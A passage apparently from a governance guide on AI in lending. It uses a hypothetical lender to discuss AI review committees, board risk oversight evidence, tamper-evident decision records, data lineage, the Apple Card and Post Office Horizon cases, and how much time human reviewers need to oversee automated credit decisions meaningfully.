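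Its scope may also leave a gap. The bank defines AI as computer systems that can perform tasks typically requiring human intelligence. The overdraft calculator did only simple arithmetic, so it would probably have fallen outside that definition. Northmere's committee avoids this gap because its referral tests depend on how the software affects customers.

HSBC's board determines the total level and types of risk, according to the bank's *Internal control*. IMD, a Swiss business school, reports that the bank has set up a Group AI Review Committee and placed AI Review Councils in its business lines. Councils close to the products can understand them better than a distant committee can. It is not clear from their names whether the councils can refuse a proposal, or whether a business head chairs the council that reviews her own products.

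DBS, a Singaporean bank, sets its risk appetite through a committee of its board, the Board Risk Management Committee, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Below board level, a Responsible Data Use committee in the bank's operations division oversees how the division uses AI, according to WatersTechnology's *Asia Awards 2025*. The bank's chief risk officer says in the *CRO statement* that DBS strengthened its oversight of AI in 2025, including its committees.

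One committee could not review all of DBS's AI. DBS's *CIO statement* reports over 2,000 AI models in more than 430 uses. Spending twenty minutes on each use would take 143 hours, or about six years of Northmere's monthly meetings. DBS therefore has to leave most reviews to staff below the board, and its directors have to rely on them to judge what to escalate.

In a write-up of an award to DBS, the research firm Celent reports that more than 20 uses of generative AI passed the bank's review, and that the average time for such projects to produce value fell from 18 months to two or three. Celent does not report how many uses the bank refused. The process may be faster because teams reuse controls that have already worked, or because reviewers ask fewer questions.

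JPMorgan's board also has a risk committee, so at all four banks directors deal with AI as one risk among many. At Commonwealth Bank, HSBC and DBS, the bodies that examine particular uses appear to be management committees. This division of work is sensible, but the existence of an AI committee does not show that directors have discussed the bank's credit model.

### Evidence from bank boards

The closest evidence on whether board oversight improves results comes from studies of bank risk in general, so it applies to AI oversight only by analogy. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at US bank holding companies. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. *Risk governance*, another study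 of US bank holding companies, found that those whose boards adopted formal practices for setting risk appetite performed significantly better.

These are correlations. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful chief risk officer and lend carefully, so the officer may not have caused the better results.

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 makes a better test possible. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had them and others had to create them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises research by four economists that compared how risk changed in the two groups between 2005 and 2018. The research also compared banks that had to create a committee with banks below the threshold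 that had none.

The economists measured risk in five ways, including swings in the share price and the level of bad loans, and ran 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them and significantly higher in 14%, and the other 83% showed no significant effect. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the reductions are roughly as frequent as they would be if the committees did nothing. The increases are more frequent than that, but the 120 versions reuse the same banks, so they are not separate tests. The economists concluded that the mandate had no effect on risk.

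This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns banks that the law forced to set up committees, and they may have complied by appointing weak ones. A good committee might also let a bank take more risk because directors understand the risk better, and by the study's measure that would be a failure. The economists also did not measure harm to customers.

Both findings can be true if the strength of risk oversight matters more than its existence. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how powerful and independent the risk staff were, while the Dodd-Frank study measured what happened when banks had to fill a gap in the organisation chart. For Northmere, this favours putting less effort into another committee and more into the chief risk officer's rank, pay and direct access to directors. That is a guess, because nobody has shown that the correlation in the earlier study is causal.

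### The West Midlands police committee

The best public record of an ethics committee's advice comes from West Midlands Police, an English force whose Data Analytics Lab builds predictive tools. Under the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee gives independent advice on the lab's work to the chief constable and the elected commissioner who oversees the force. Its members include academics, lay people and police representatives. It has no budget or powers, but most of its papers are public. Like credit models, some of the lab's tools use past records to estimate what a person will do.

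Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the committee's documents and conducted 26 interviews for *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*. Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, which is a reason for some caution about the favourable findings, but the interviews also contain many complaints.

One project from a national programme aimed to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers told the committee that the predictions were 54% accurate. The committee repeatedly objected that this was too low, while others defended the result. A coding error that the committee had not found then came to light, and the true figure was much lower. The programme shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

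The committee also influenced a model that estimates whether an offender will go on to commit more harmful crimes. After committee members raised concerns about bias, the lab removed records of police searches that had found nothing. A police interviewee said this did not reduce the model's accuracy.

The published papers also show smaller changes. In the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *WMP & Home Office Responses May 2020* (2020), members questioned a statement that there were "no plans" to share a modern-slavery model's output with immigration authorities, pointing out that this was not a commitment. The police had to answer in writing. The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2022) recorded that analysts had added social and economic factors to a study of knife crime after earlier advice. The West Midlands Police Ethics Panel, the committee's present form, reported in its *Annual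 Report 2024/25* that the force made a telephone chatbot tell callers they were not speaking to a person and let them reach one. The panel also asked to see a model of stalking risk again after further development.

Committee members could still miss problems in the figures. In 2021–22, the police reported that the model of reoffending had an accuracy of 92% but a precision of only 38%, meaning that most of the people it flagged did not go on to commit a more harmful crime. The other published rates imply that about 54 of every 1,000 offenders would move on to more harmful crime, and that the model would correctly flag 41 of them and wrongly flag 66 other people. Precision had fallen since the first tests, while accuracy had hardly changed. Oswald and colleagues found no record in the minutes that the committee commented on the fall when it received the evaluation in November 2022. The minutes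 are not a full transcript, but a committee that included computer scientists may well have missed the fall, and a bank's directors could miss one just as easily.

The committee also had no clear procedure for bringing a project back for review after launch, so members often did not learn how officers used a tool or whom it affected. One member said the lab made revisions that did not necessarily fix the problem.

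The committee's power was partly informal. A police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, although the committee had no authority to give or withhold it. Lab staff also warned colleagues that they would not defend certain ideas in front of the committee, so some bad proposals were probably dropped before they reached the minutes.

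### How the Google and Axon boards broke down

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI. It cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member had already withdrawn. Google had chosen the members itself and announced them before building any agreement on who should serve. The council was to meet only four times that year and could not stop a project, so people who disliked its membership had little reason to support it.

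Axon, which makes Taser weapons and body cameras for police, had an ethics board that worked for several years. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the members voted eight to four against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Members had urged the company to hold back, and nine of them resigned. Axon then paused the project.

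The Axon board's advice had influenced the company when the company was willing to wait. When the chief executive wanted to act quickly, the members could only resign and explain why publicly. That seems to have worked, but they could do it only once. If the chief executive had been required to answer the board's vote in writing before any announcement, the members could have objected without resigning.

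### Legitimacy without power

Critics argue that ethics committees mainly protect the firm's reputation. A lender can tell a journalist that an ethics committee reviewed its credit model, and few readers will ask what the committee concluded. The firm also chooses the members, decides which papers they see, and can decline to reappoint those who object too often.

Defenders reply that counting refusals misses most of a committee's work, because sponsors change or abandon proposals to avoid a refusal. Several West Midlands projects support this view. Axon's history supports both sides, since the company followed its board on face recognition but ignored it on drones. Advice probably works best when the sponsor is uncertain and worst when the chief executive badly wants the product. Customers need protection most in the second case, so a bank's committee should have the power to refuse proposals.

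Existing records rarely settle the argument for a particular firm. Even in the West Midlands, Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically showed whether the police had followed the advice on each project. Northmere can avoid that gap by keeping the submitted version of every proposal, the committee's advice, the version launched and the results a year later. It should also keep withdrawn proposals and the sponsors' reasons for withdrawing them.

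The register should include an estimate of what each recommendation would cost, made before anyone decides whether to follow it. Suppose the committee makes 40 recommendations, of which 30 are cheap, such as clearer wording in a letter, and ten would reduce Northmere's income. Northmere follows 28 of them, or 70%. If those were 27 of the cheap ones and only one of the expensive ones, the critics are largely right. If the 28 included most of the expensive ones, the defenders have a good case.

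Even that would not show whether customers were better off. To test this directly, Northmere could send a random half of its moderately risky proposals to the committee and the rest through ordinary review, then count how many in each group needed a serious repair within a year. If the committee cut the share needing one from 40% to 20%, Northmere would need about 160 proposals in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 proposals a year, collecting them would take more than five years, and following up the last ones would take another year. Five lenders of the same size could finish the test together in a little over two years if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious repair.

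## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Board reports and committee registers cover thousands of decisions at once, so when a refused applicant complains or a court asks about her case, the lender needs the audit trail for that one decision. Traceability means that someone can use this trail to reconstruct how the lender reached the decision and which software and people took part. A lender may have recorded all the necessary data and still be unable to do this if the application is in one system, the score in another and the refusal letter in a third, and each system overwrites its old values.

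### The record of one refusal

Suppose a woman who earns £600 a week, or £31,200 a year, applied to Northmere on 3 March 2026. Two days earlier, the supplier of bank data had begun labelling weekly wages "monthly". The software refused her application. She asked for a review, and an underwriter reversed the refusal. This example uses a simplified model to keep the arithmetic short.

| What Northmere stores | In this case |
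|---|---|
| Application and time received | No. 20418; 3 March 2026, 19:42:07 |
| Inputs as received from the applicant | Income £31,200 |
| Inputs as received from the supplier of bank data | Pay £600, labelled "monthly"; format version 8 |
| Inputs as received from the credit bureau | Debts £3,600; no missed payments in the past year |
| Inputs after conversion | Income £7,200; conversion program 2.3 |
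| Model version and score | Cards 4.1; 7.6% |
| Cut-offs and rule version | Approve below 4%, refer from 4% to 6%, refuse above 6%; rules 12 |
| Decision, who or what made it, and when | Refused by software, 19:42:11 |
| Reasons sent to the applicant | "Income too low for the credit requested", 19:42:15 |
| Review | Requested 5 March; underwriter 31 opened the file on 9 March at 09:10 and closed it at 09:24 |
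| Override and its reason | Approved; code "wrong income"; payslip shows weekly pay |

The record contains both the income she typed and the income the software used, and they differ by £24,000. Northmere refers applications with conflicting data to its staff, but in this example its check for conflicts compares only names and addresses, so it misses the difference.

Some entries become useful only later. The times in the review entry show that the underwriter spent 14 minutes on the file, whereas 14 seconds would suggest she had just clicked through. The code "wrong income" lets Northmere count similar cases with a quick search. If underwriters gave reasons only in their own words, somebody would have to read every file.

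Generative AI needs additional entries. The Financial Stability Board suggests keeping track of the versions of prompts and the model's settings.

### Replaying the refusal

In November an auditor who had no part in building the model picks this case. Version 4.1 of the simplified model first computes

*z* = −3.6 + 2.2 × (debts / income) + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year)

and then turns *z* into a probability of default, where e is about 2.718:

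*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The auditor starts with the supplier's data. Because of the label, conversion program 2.3 multiplies £600 by 12 and gets £7,200. The debts of £3,600 are 0.50 of that income. With no missed payments, *z* is −3.6 + 1.1 = −2.5, so *p* is 7.6%. This is above 6%, so the software refuses the application under version 12 of the rules. All the auditor's figures match the record.

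She then multiplies the pay by 52 instead. Income rises to £31,200, the ratio of debts to income falls to 0.115 and *p* falls to 3.4%, low enough for the software to approve the card without a referral. The model and the cut-offs therefore worked as intended, and the fault was in the label and the program that relied on it.

The auditor needs both the original data and the version of each program that processed the data for the decision. If Northmere had kept only the converted income, she would have started from £7,200, reached 7.6% again and wrongly concluded that the refusal was correct. If Northmere had kept the supplier's data but not the old conversion program, she would have run the repaired one, reached 3.4% and been unable to explain why the software refused the applicant.

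Machine-learning models are harder to replay than a formula because their results can depend on the versions of other software they use, and sometimes on random numbers. Northmere should therefore keep each model and everything it depends on in a form that still runs. For the vendor's fraud score, Northmere can store only what it sent, what it received and the vendor's version number. These records prove what the score was, but not how the vendor's model produced it.

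A missing entry is easiest to repair the next morning, while the data still exist elsewhere, so Northmere could automatically replay a few of each day's decisions and alert its engineers to any score that differs from the original.

### Exposing a later edit

Replaying a decision proves little if someone has changed the record. Suppose a credit officer breaks the rules by approving a friend who scored 7.6%, then later changes the stored score to 5.8% so that the approval looks like an ordinary referral.

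Northmere can expose the edit with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same data always give the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Northmere stores each record with a hash of its content and of the previous record's hash:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is record number *i*, *H* is the hash function and *h*(*i* − 1) is the hash stored with the previous record. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

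A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 37 and the new record by 91, adds the two results and keeps the last three digits. Each record is a score in tenths of a percent, and the chain starts from a hash of 0. The first three applicants scored 3.1%, 7.6% and 5.2%.

| Record | Calculation | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: score 31 | 37 × 0 + 91 × 31 = 2,821 | 821 | 821 |
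| 2: score 76, later changed to 58 | 37 × 821 + 91 × 76 = 37,293 | 293 | 655 |
| 3: score 52 | 37 × 293 + 91 × 52 = 15,573 | 573 | 967 |

An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 655, which does not match the stored 293. If the officer has also replaced 293 with 655, the third hash no longer matches. If the officer has replaced that too, the chain is consistent again and the auditor cannot detect the edit from the chain alone. Somebody the officer cannot influence must therefore hold a copy of the latest hash. If Northmere sends it to internal audit every hour, the auditors have 573 on file and will notice that the chain now ends in 967.

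The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so the officer could soon find another false record that still gives 573. SHA-256, a widely used function, has about 10^77 possible results, and its designers intended to make such a search hopeless.

When the underwriter overrides the refusal, Northmere leaves the original record unchanged and adds a new one that refers to it, as an accountant corrects a wrong entry with a second entry. Hashes can also fail to match without any tampering. If engineers move the records to a system that writes dates differently, every hash will fail, so they need to verify the old chain before the move and start a new one after it.

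The chain cannot show that the records are complete. If the software crashes after refusing an applicant but before writing the record, the case never enters the chain and every hash still matches. Northmere can detect this by comparing the number of applications with the number of records. If its website received 10,000 applications and the chain gained 9,988 records, 12 are missing. The same comparison would also show a shortfall if someone deleted the newest records before the next copy went to the auditors.

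The chain also cannot show that the records are true. The income of £7,200 was already wrong when the software stored it, and only evidence from outside the system, such as the payslip, could reveal that.

### Rules for US brokers

The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, has long required brokers to protect their electronic records against later changes. Under the earlier version of Rule 17a-4, brokers had to use "write once, read many" storage, which nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC amended the rule in 2022 to let brokers use either this storage or an audit trail. According to Ascensus' *SEC Final Rule on Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements Set for Publication*, the amendments took effect on 3 January 2023.

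Under the audit-trail option, a firm may alter a record if its system can recreate the original. The system has to keep every change and deletion, the time of each and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. It must also automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, according to *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a chart by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. FINRA adds that firms can apparently use write-once storage for some records and the audit trail for others.

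Northmere is a lender, so the rule does not apply to it, but the two options suit different parts of its records. Write-once storage works well for the hourly hashes, which are tiny, contain no customer data and should never change. An audit trail is more practical for customer records because they need corrections and eventually deletion.

*SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the audit trail covers only the final records that the rules require, not drafts. A broker has to protect its daily list of trades but not each version of the list during the day. This is sensible for trades, where the final list contains the facts. A lender that followed the same approach might keep the underwriter's final decision but lose the software's original recommendation, and then could not tell whether the underwriter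 had overridden it. WilmerHale also notes that firms may identify people by a code instead of a name, as Northmere does with underwriter 31.

### A standard for AI logs

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard, covers logging by AI systems of all kinds. A log entry can include a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data themselves and a level of urgency. Under the draft, software errors, signs of drift and human interventions can all trigger an entry. Times must be accurate enough for their purpose, and if a time does not include its time zone, there must be a way to work it out. This matters when a lender combines records from several systems, because a refusal letter may appear to precede the decision if one clock is an hour off.

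The draft lets each organisation choose which events to log, based on risk. Logs must let people connect related events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A lender that thinks of risk mainly as unpaid loans could therefore keep detailed records of approvals and less detailed records of refusals. But it would have to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, where an auditor could challenge them.

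ISO/IEC also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. In the case of Northmere's wage error, nobody could have traced the fault without the supplier's "monthly" label, yet few developers would have thought the label worth keeping before it changed.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft but was not finished. A European companion, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. It is the one meant to help firms comply with the EU's AI Act, because authorities will presume that a firm that follows such a standard meets the corresponding duties. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that EN 18229-1 refers to the international standard for help. A lender that builds its logs now can use the drafts as a checklist, but shouldn't tell its board that it complies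 with either standard.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Legal minimum retention periods, such as the AI Act's six months for logs, are too short for finding old errors. Wells Fargo began wrongly refusing mortgage customers in 2010 but did not disclose the error until 2018. If it had deleted each file after two years, it could not have identified the first customers affected.

Northmere's wage fault also shows why a lender should be able to search the records of people who never complained. The fault caused 4,500 wrongful refusals in the last 30 days of the quarter, but reviewers reversed only 420 refusals for any reason that quarter, so at least 4,080 of these applicants received no correction. Most of them probably assumed they were too poor for a card. Using the original data, Northmere can rerun every affected application with the correct income and write to the people it should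 have accepted.

Privacy is a reason to keep less data. An applicant's bank transactions may reveal her medicines, her religion and whom she lives with. Northmere would be storing such details about many people who never became customers, and a thief who broke into the archive would get them all.

Northmere could keep the full transactions for three months, while it replays decisions and looks for faults, and then delete everything except the pay entries, their labels and any totals the model used. It could keep this smaller record for six years, since most contract claims in England must begin within that time. After the first three months, Northmere could no longer trace an error in adding up the other transactions, but that seems acceptable if the early replays recalculate the totals.

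Deleting a record makes its hash in the chain impossible to check. Northmere can avoid this by encrypting each applicant's record with a separate key and calculating the hashes from the encrypted version. When the six years end, it destroys every copy of the key. The chain can still be verified, but nobody can read the record. Northmere's lawyers should check whether the data protection authority accepts this as deletion.

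Storage is cheap. If a record with all its transactions takes 200 kilobytes, 10,000 applications a day produce 730 gigabytes a year. At 2p per gigabyte a month, storing one year's records costs about £175 a year. Most of the expense comes from connecting the systems, controlling who can read the archive and keeping old models in working order.

ISO/IEC warns that logging can also slow the system down, and its draft requires firms to document what happens when logging fails. For credit cards, Northmere can withhold a decision until it has stored the record, since an applicant can wait a few minutes. A customer paying at a shop till can't wait that long, so if the fraud log fails, Northmere should probably keep screening payments, store the records temporarily and check afterwards that none are missing.

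### Storing the reasons or working them out later

Northmere must store the exact reasons it sent to each applicant, because it cannot otherwise prove what it told them. It can calculate fuller explanations, such as how much each input contributed to the score, either for every applicant at the time of the decision or only when someone asks. Only 1,200 applicants asked for a review last quarter, out of 900,000 applications, so waiting would save a great deal of computing.

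But a later calculation may give different reasons, even with the same model and inputs. Suppose an applicant's debts are 0.50 of her income and she has missed one payment. A common method compares each input with a typical value. If the average applicant has debts of 0.20 of income and 0.1 missed payments, her debts add 2.2 × 0.30 = 0.66 to *z* and her missed payment adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal. If Northmere instead compares her with approved applicants, who average debts of 0.10 of income and 0.05 missed payments, the figures become 0.88 and 0.76, and her debts are the main reason.

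Both calculations are correct, but after a complaint, staff might choose the comparison that looks best for the lender. Northmere should therefore store the main reasons, the method and the comparison group when it makes the decision, and should use the same settings to calculate any further detail on request.

### Data lineage at the largest banks

To reconstruct a decision, a bank has to know where each input came from and what happened to it on the way (its data lineage). The best evidence on how well banks can do this comes from BCBS 239, a set of principles that the Basel Committee, the main international body of bank supervisors, published in 2013. The principles cover the figures banks use to manage risk, such as total lending to one company, but not individual decisions about customers.

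In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), supervisors rated 31 of the world's most important banks on data from June 2022. Only two banks fully complied with all the principles, seven years after the expected date, and no principle was fully met at every bank. Several banks lacked complete data lineage, which made faults in the data harder to detect. The committee blamed old and fragmented computer systems, manual work and boards that gave the subject too little attention and money.

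No bank had complied fully when the previous report came out in 2020, so there was some progress. But average ratings for the accuracy and timeliness of risk reporting fell between 2019 and 2022. The banks may not have got worse, because some supervisors had begun to inspect them more closely. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision still described lineage as a challenge in its January newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026). Banks find it expensive to trace data through many systems and to keep the record of its path up to date as those systems change.

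The ratings do not measure how many credit decisions a bank could reconstruct. A new lender with one credit card and one database may find reconstruction much easier than a global bank that has been acquiring other companies for decades. But if a large bank cannot trace its own risk figures, an auditor has good reason to ask it to replay a credit decision before believing that it can trace a refusal.

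### Tracing, explaining and justifying at Apple Card

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and Goldman was responsible for the credit decisions. In November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He suspected sex discrimination and said a customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference in limits.

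The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), Goldman supplied data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Analysts used regression to compare men and women with similar credit characteristics and found that they had similar outcomes. The investigators also asked about each person who had complained to the department, and in every case the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as income, debts or missed payments. The department found no unlawful discrimination.

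Goldman could therefore trace its decisions. Without the stored data, the dispute would still have rested on anecdotes. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender treats groups differently needs the records of every applicant, including those who were satisfied.

Explaining a decision is a separate task, and the bank did it badly. The factors were in its files, but the people who complained learned them only later, if at all. US law required reasons for refusals but not for low limits. Goldman also made new cardholders wait six months before appealing against their limits. The department blamed poor customer service and transparency for much of the confusion, and noted that the bank had faced pressure to launch by a particular date.

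Justifying a decision means showing that it was right to make it that way. A lender can trace and explain a decision even if it rests on a wrong figure or an unfair rule. In the Apple Card case, one spouse often had a thinner credit history, for instance because only the other was named on the mortgage. The regression treats this as a legitimate difference, and the law allows lenders to do the same, but whether credit scoring should work this way is a political and ethical question. The department called for changes to credit scoring and the law.

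Within days of the complaints on Twitter, Goldman reviewed the files of the entrepreneur's wife and the wife of an Apple co-founder, and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. Either the original limits had been too cautious or the bank gave way to bad publicity, and nobody could tell which from an account of how the software had set the limits.

Another weakness of a regression is that it relies on the recorded inputs being correct. If analysts ran one on Northmere's data, they would find that the lender refused weekly-paid applicants about as often as others with the same recorded income. They might then clear the lender, because its converted data shows these applicants earning £7,200 a year. Analysts should therefore check a sample of the recorded incomes against payslips before running the regression.

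Good records in one part of a business also do not guarantee good treatment of customers in another. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* announced a later action against Apple and Goldman over practices that affected hundreds of thousands of Apple Card users and led to wrongful charges, mishandled disputes and damaged credit reports.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Sub-postmasters run local post offices in the UK. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. When the system showed a cash shortfall in a branch, the Post Office often demanded that the sub-postmaster repay it, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. The BBC reported in 2025 that more than 900 were falsely accused when the system was at fault. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes consequences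 that ranged from liability for small sums to wrongful imprisonment.

About 555 people sued the Post Office. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* reports that the judge accepted their main arguments without reservation. In 2019 he found that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

A more complete audit trail might not have prevented this. Suppose a branch receives £8,000 in cash and the software records the delivery twice. The accounts then show £16,000, the drawer contains £8,000, and the sub-postmaster appears to have lost the rest. A hash chain would protect the second entry as well as the first. An investigator who replayed the records would get the same shortfall every time and might take this as proof of theft. A chain could have exposed changes to old records, but not a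 new false entry made with a valid login.

The Post Office's deeper failure was to trust its records over the people who disputed them. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that a number of employees, some senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained the "fiction" that its data were reliable, and the sub-postmasters had little access to the information that could have proved otherwise.

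A lender has the same advantage over a refused applicant, because it owns both the software and the records. Northmere can reduce this advantage by showing applicants the main inputs it used and by accepting a payslip as evidence against its own data. It should not require applicants to prove how the software went wrong, since they cannot inspect it.

Northmere should also keep a list of known faults, with the program versions and dates they affected, and link it to the decision records. If the underwriter who read the payslip on 9 March had been able to add the wage error to such a list that morning, every colleague who later opened a file from conversion program 2.3 would have known to check how often the applicant was paid.

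## Deciding where people review or overrule the system

The underwriter who found the wage error on 9 March opened the file only because the applicant had asked for a review. By then the error had caused the software to wrongly refuse about 1,200 people, and nobody had looked at most of their files. A lender has to decide in advance which decisions its staff will see, when, and what they can change.

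### Six forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board's draft lists six common forms of human oversight, which a firm can combine.

| Form | What people do | Where it fits best | Example at Northmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each decision before it takes effect | High stakes, low volume, time to think | Closing a customer's account |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watch the system and step in on exceptions | High volume, mostly routine cases | Card applications |
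| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from monitoring software | More models than staff can watch | Alert when one group's refusals jump |
| Human-in-command | Set limits on what the system may do | Systems that act with little supervision | Ban on inferring health from payments |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Fast decisions whose harm mounts up quickly | Fraud model that starts blocking genuine payments |
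| Contestability | Reconsider a decision when a customer objects | Errors that the customer can recognise and staff can reverse | Refused card applications |

Suppose Northmere considers closing 20 accounts a day. A mistake could leave someone unable to pay for food, and reopening the account a week later would not undo that. Staff have time to read 20 files, so a person should approve every closure.

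A shop till needs an answer in about a second, so nobody can approve each card payment. Northmere can monitor how many payments the fraud model blocks, switch the model off if the number jumps, and let customers release a wrongly blocked payment by replying to a text message. When Northmere buys a fraud model, it should check that staff can release payments too.

Card applications fall in between. The process as a whole is human-on-the-loop, although the referrals are human-in-the-loop. Northmere can easily reverse a refusal a week later, but an approval is harder to reverse because the customer may already have spent the money.

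Monitoring software can share the faults of the system it monitors. If Northmere's alerts compared refusal rates only among people with the same recorded income, the wage error would never trigger an alert, because the recorded incomes were wrong. The Financial Stability Board says that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

A kill switch needs a plan for the work the system was doing. If Northmere turned off the whole card model, 10,000 applications a day would go to staff who can handle about 800. The draft also allows for a gradual handover from software to people. In the wage case, Northmere could suspend only the automatic refusals of people with weekly pay. That would leave 310 applications a day waiting, which is manageable for a few days. The trigger should be in writing, and someone on duty at weekends should have the power to act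 on it.

### Minutes per case

Northmere's underwriters review 800 referrals a day, 8% of all applications. At about 15 minutes each, these take 200 hours a day. Suppose a manager cuts the allowance to 6 minutes. The referrals would then take 800 × 6 = 4,800 minutes, or 80 hours. If each underwriter works 7 hours a day, that is the work of 11.4 people, so Northmere would keep 12.

Suppose an advertising campaign doubles applications, and referrals double too. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that opening a file and recording the decision take 2 minutes, however little thought goes into the decision.

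| | Referrals | Underwriters | Minutes per case | Minutes left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 800 | 12 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| One underwriter ill | 800 | 11 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Referrals double | 1,600 | 12 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Referrals double, staff added | 1,600 | 23 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

When referrals double and staffing doesn't, the time per case halves, but the time for judgement falls by almost three-quarters. Every file would still have an underwriter's code and a decision, so the records would show little sign of this unless someone looked at the times.

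If the underwriters insisted on 6 minutes per file, they would finish 840 files a day and leave 760. After five days, 3,800 applicants would be waiting. That is bad for the applicants, but managers can see a queue, unlike a hurried review. Northmere could then hire more people or refer fewer cases. Referring fewer means admitting that software alone decides the others and giving those applicants the rights that come with a fully automated decision, which is better than sending them to someone who has 70 seconds to think.

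The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers the same risk in an audit toolkit. In *Human review*, it tells firms to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for their tasks.

### Information the model lacks

Northmere breaks even on applicants with a 5% probability of default, so an underwriter who reviews them adds value only if she can tell the good risks from the bad.

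Suppose payslips and phone calls let her divide 100 of these files into 50 with a 2% risk and 50 with an 8% risk. On average, Northmere would earn £60 on each file in the first group and lose £60 on each in the second. If she approves only the first group, the lender gains £3,000, or £30 per file reviewed. If she only rereads the inputs the model has already used, the lender will probably gain nothing.

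At £30 an hour, a 15-minute review costs £7.50 and a 6-minute one costs £3, so the manager's cut saves £4.50 per file. If reviewers no longer have time to ring an employer or ask for a payslip, the cut could lose most of the £30.

This is also a reason to choose referrals by more than how close the score is to the cut-off. The woman whose income of £31,200 became £7,200 in the data scored 7.6%, too high for a referral, although her payslip would have shown the error. Northmere should refer applicants whose stated income differs sharply from the income in its data, whatever they score. A new fault could then add as many as 500 referrals a day, but the files would all show the same mismatch. After the first ten, an underwriter should be able to report the fault and get it fixed.

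### The UK regulator's criteria

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), explains what makes human involvement meaningful under UK law. A reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
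- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These conditions apply to every decision, and the firm should record how the person took part. The person has to take part before the firm applies the decision to the customer. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as taking part.

Spot checks aren't enough either. If Northmere's staff reread 320 of the day's 3,200 refusals before the letters went out, software alone would still have decided the other 2,880. The checks might find faults, but Northmere would still owe those people the safeguards for automated decisions.

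Human involvement can also vary within a single process. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's work on recruitment, describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. An underwriter could do the same by reading the recommended approvals closely and clicking through the recommended refusals.

Training should cover how accurate the system has been. The ICO suggested giving reviewers a sense of how often the system could be wrong, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). At Northmere, customers who scored between 3% and 4% defaulted far more often than predicted. An underwriter who knows this has better grounds to doubt a score of 4.1% than one who has only heard that models make mistakes.

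The same post said reviewers should be confident that they won't suffer for overriding the system. Few firms would openly punish an override, but a lender's records can still count against the reviewer. Suppose an underwriter overrides 40 recommended refusals, and is right that each applicant has only a 3% chance of defaulting. Northmere can expect to earn £1,600 from the 40 loans. But there is a 70% chance that at least one applicant will default, and the loss will then appear beside her code. If she had agreed with all 40 refusals, nobody would have known that she was wrong. Northmere should therefore check a sample of her files and judge her by whether she checked the evidence and gave a sensible reason. The Financial Stability Board likewise suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

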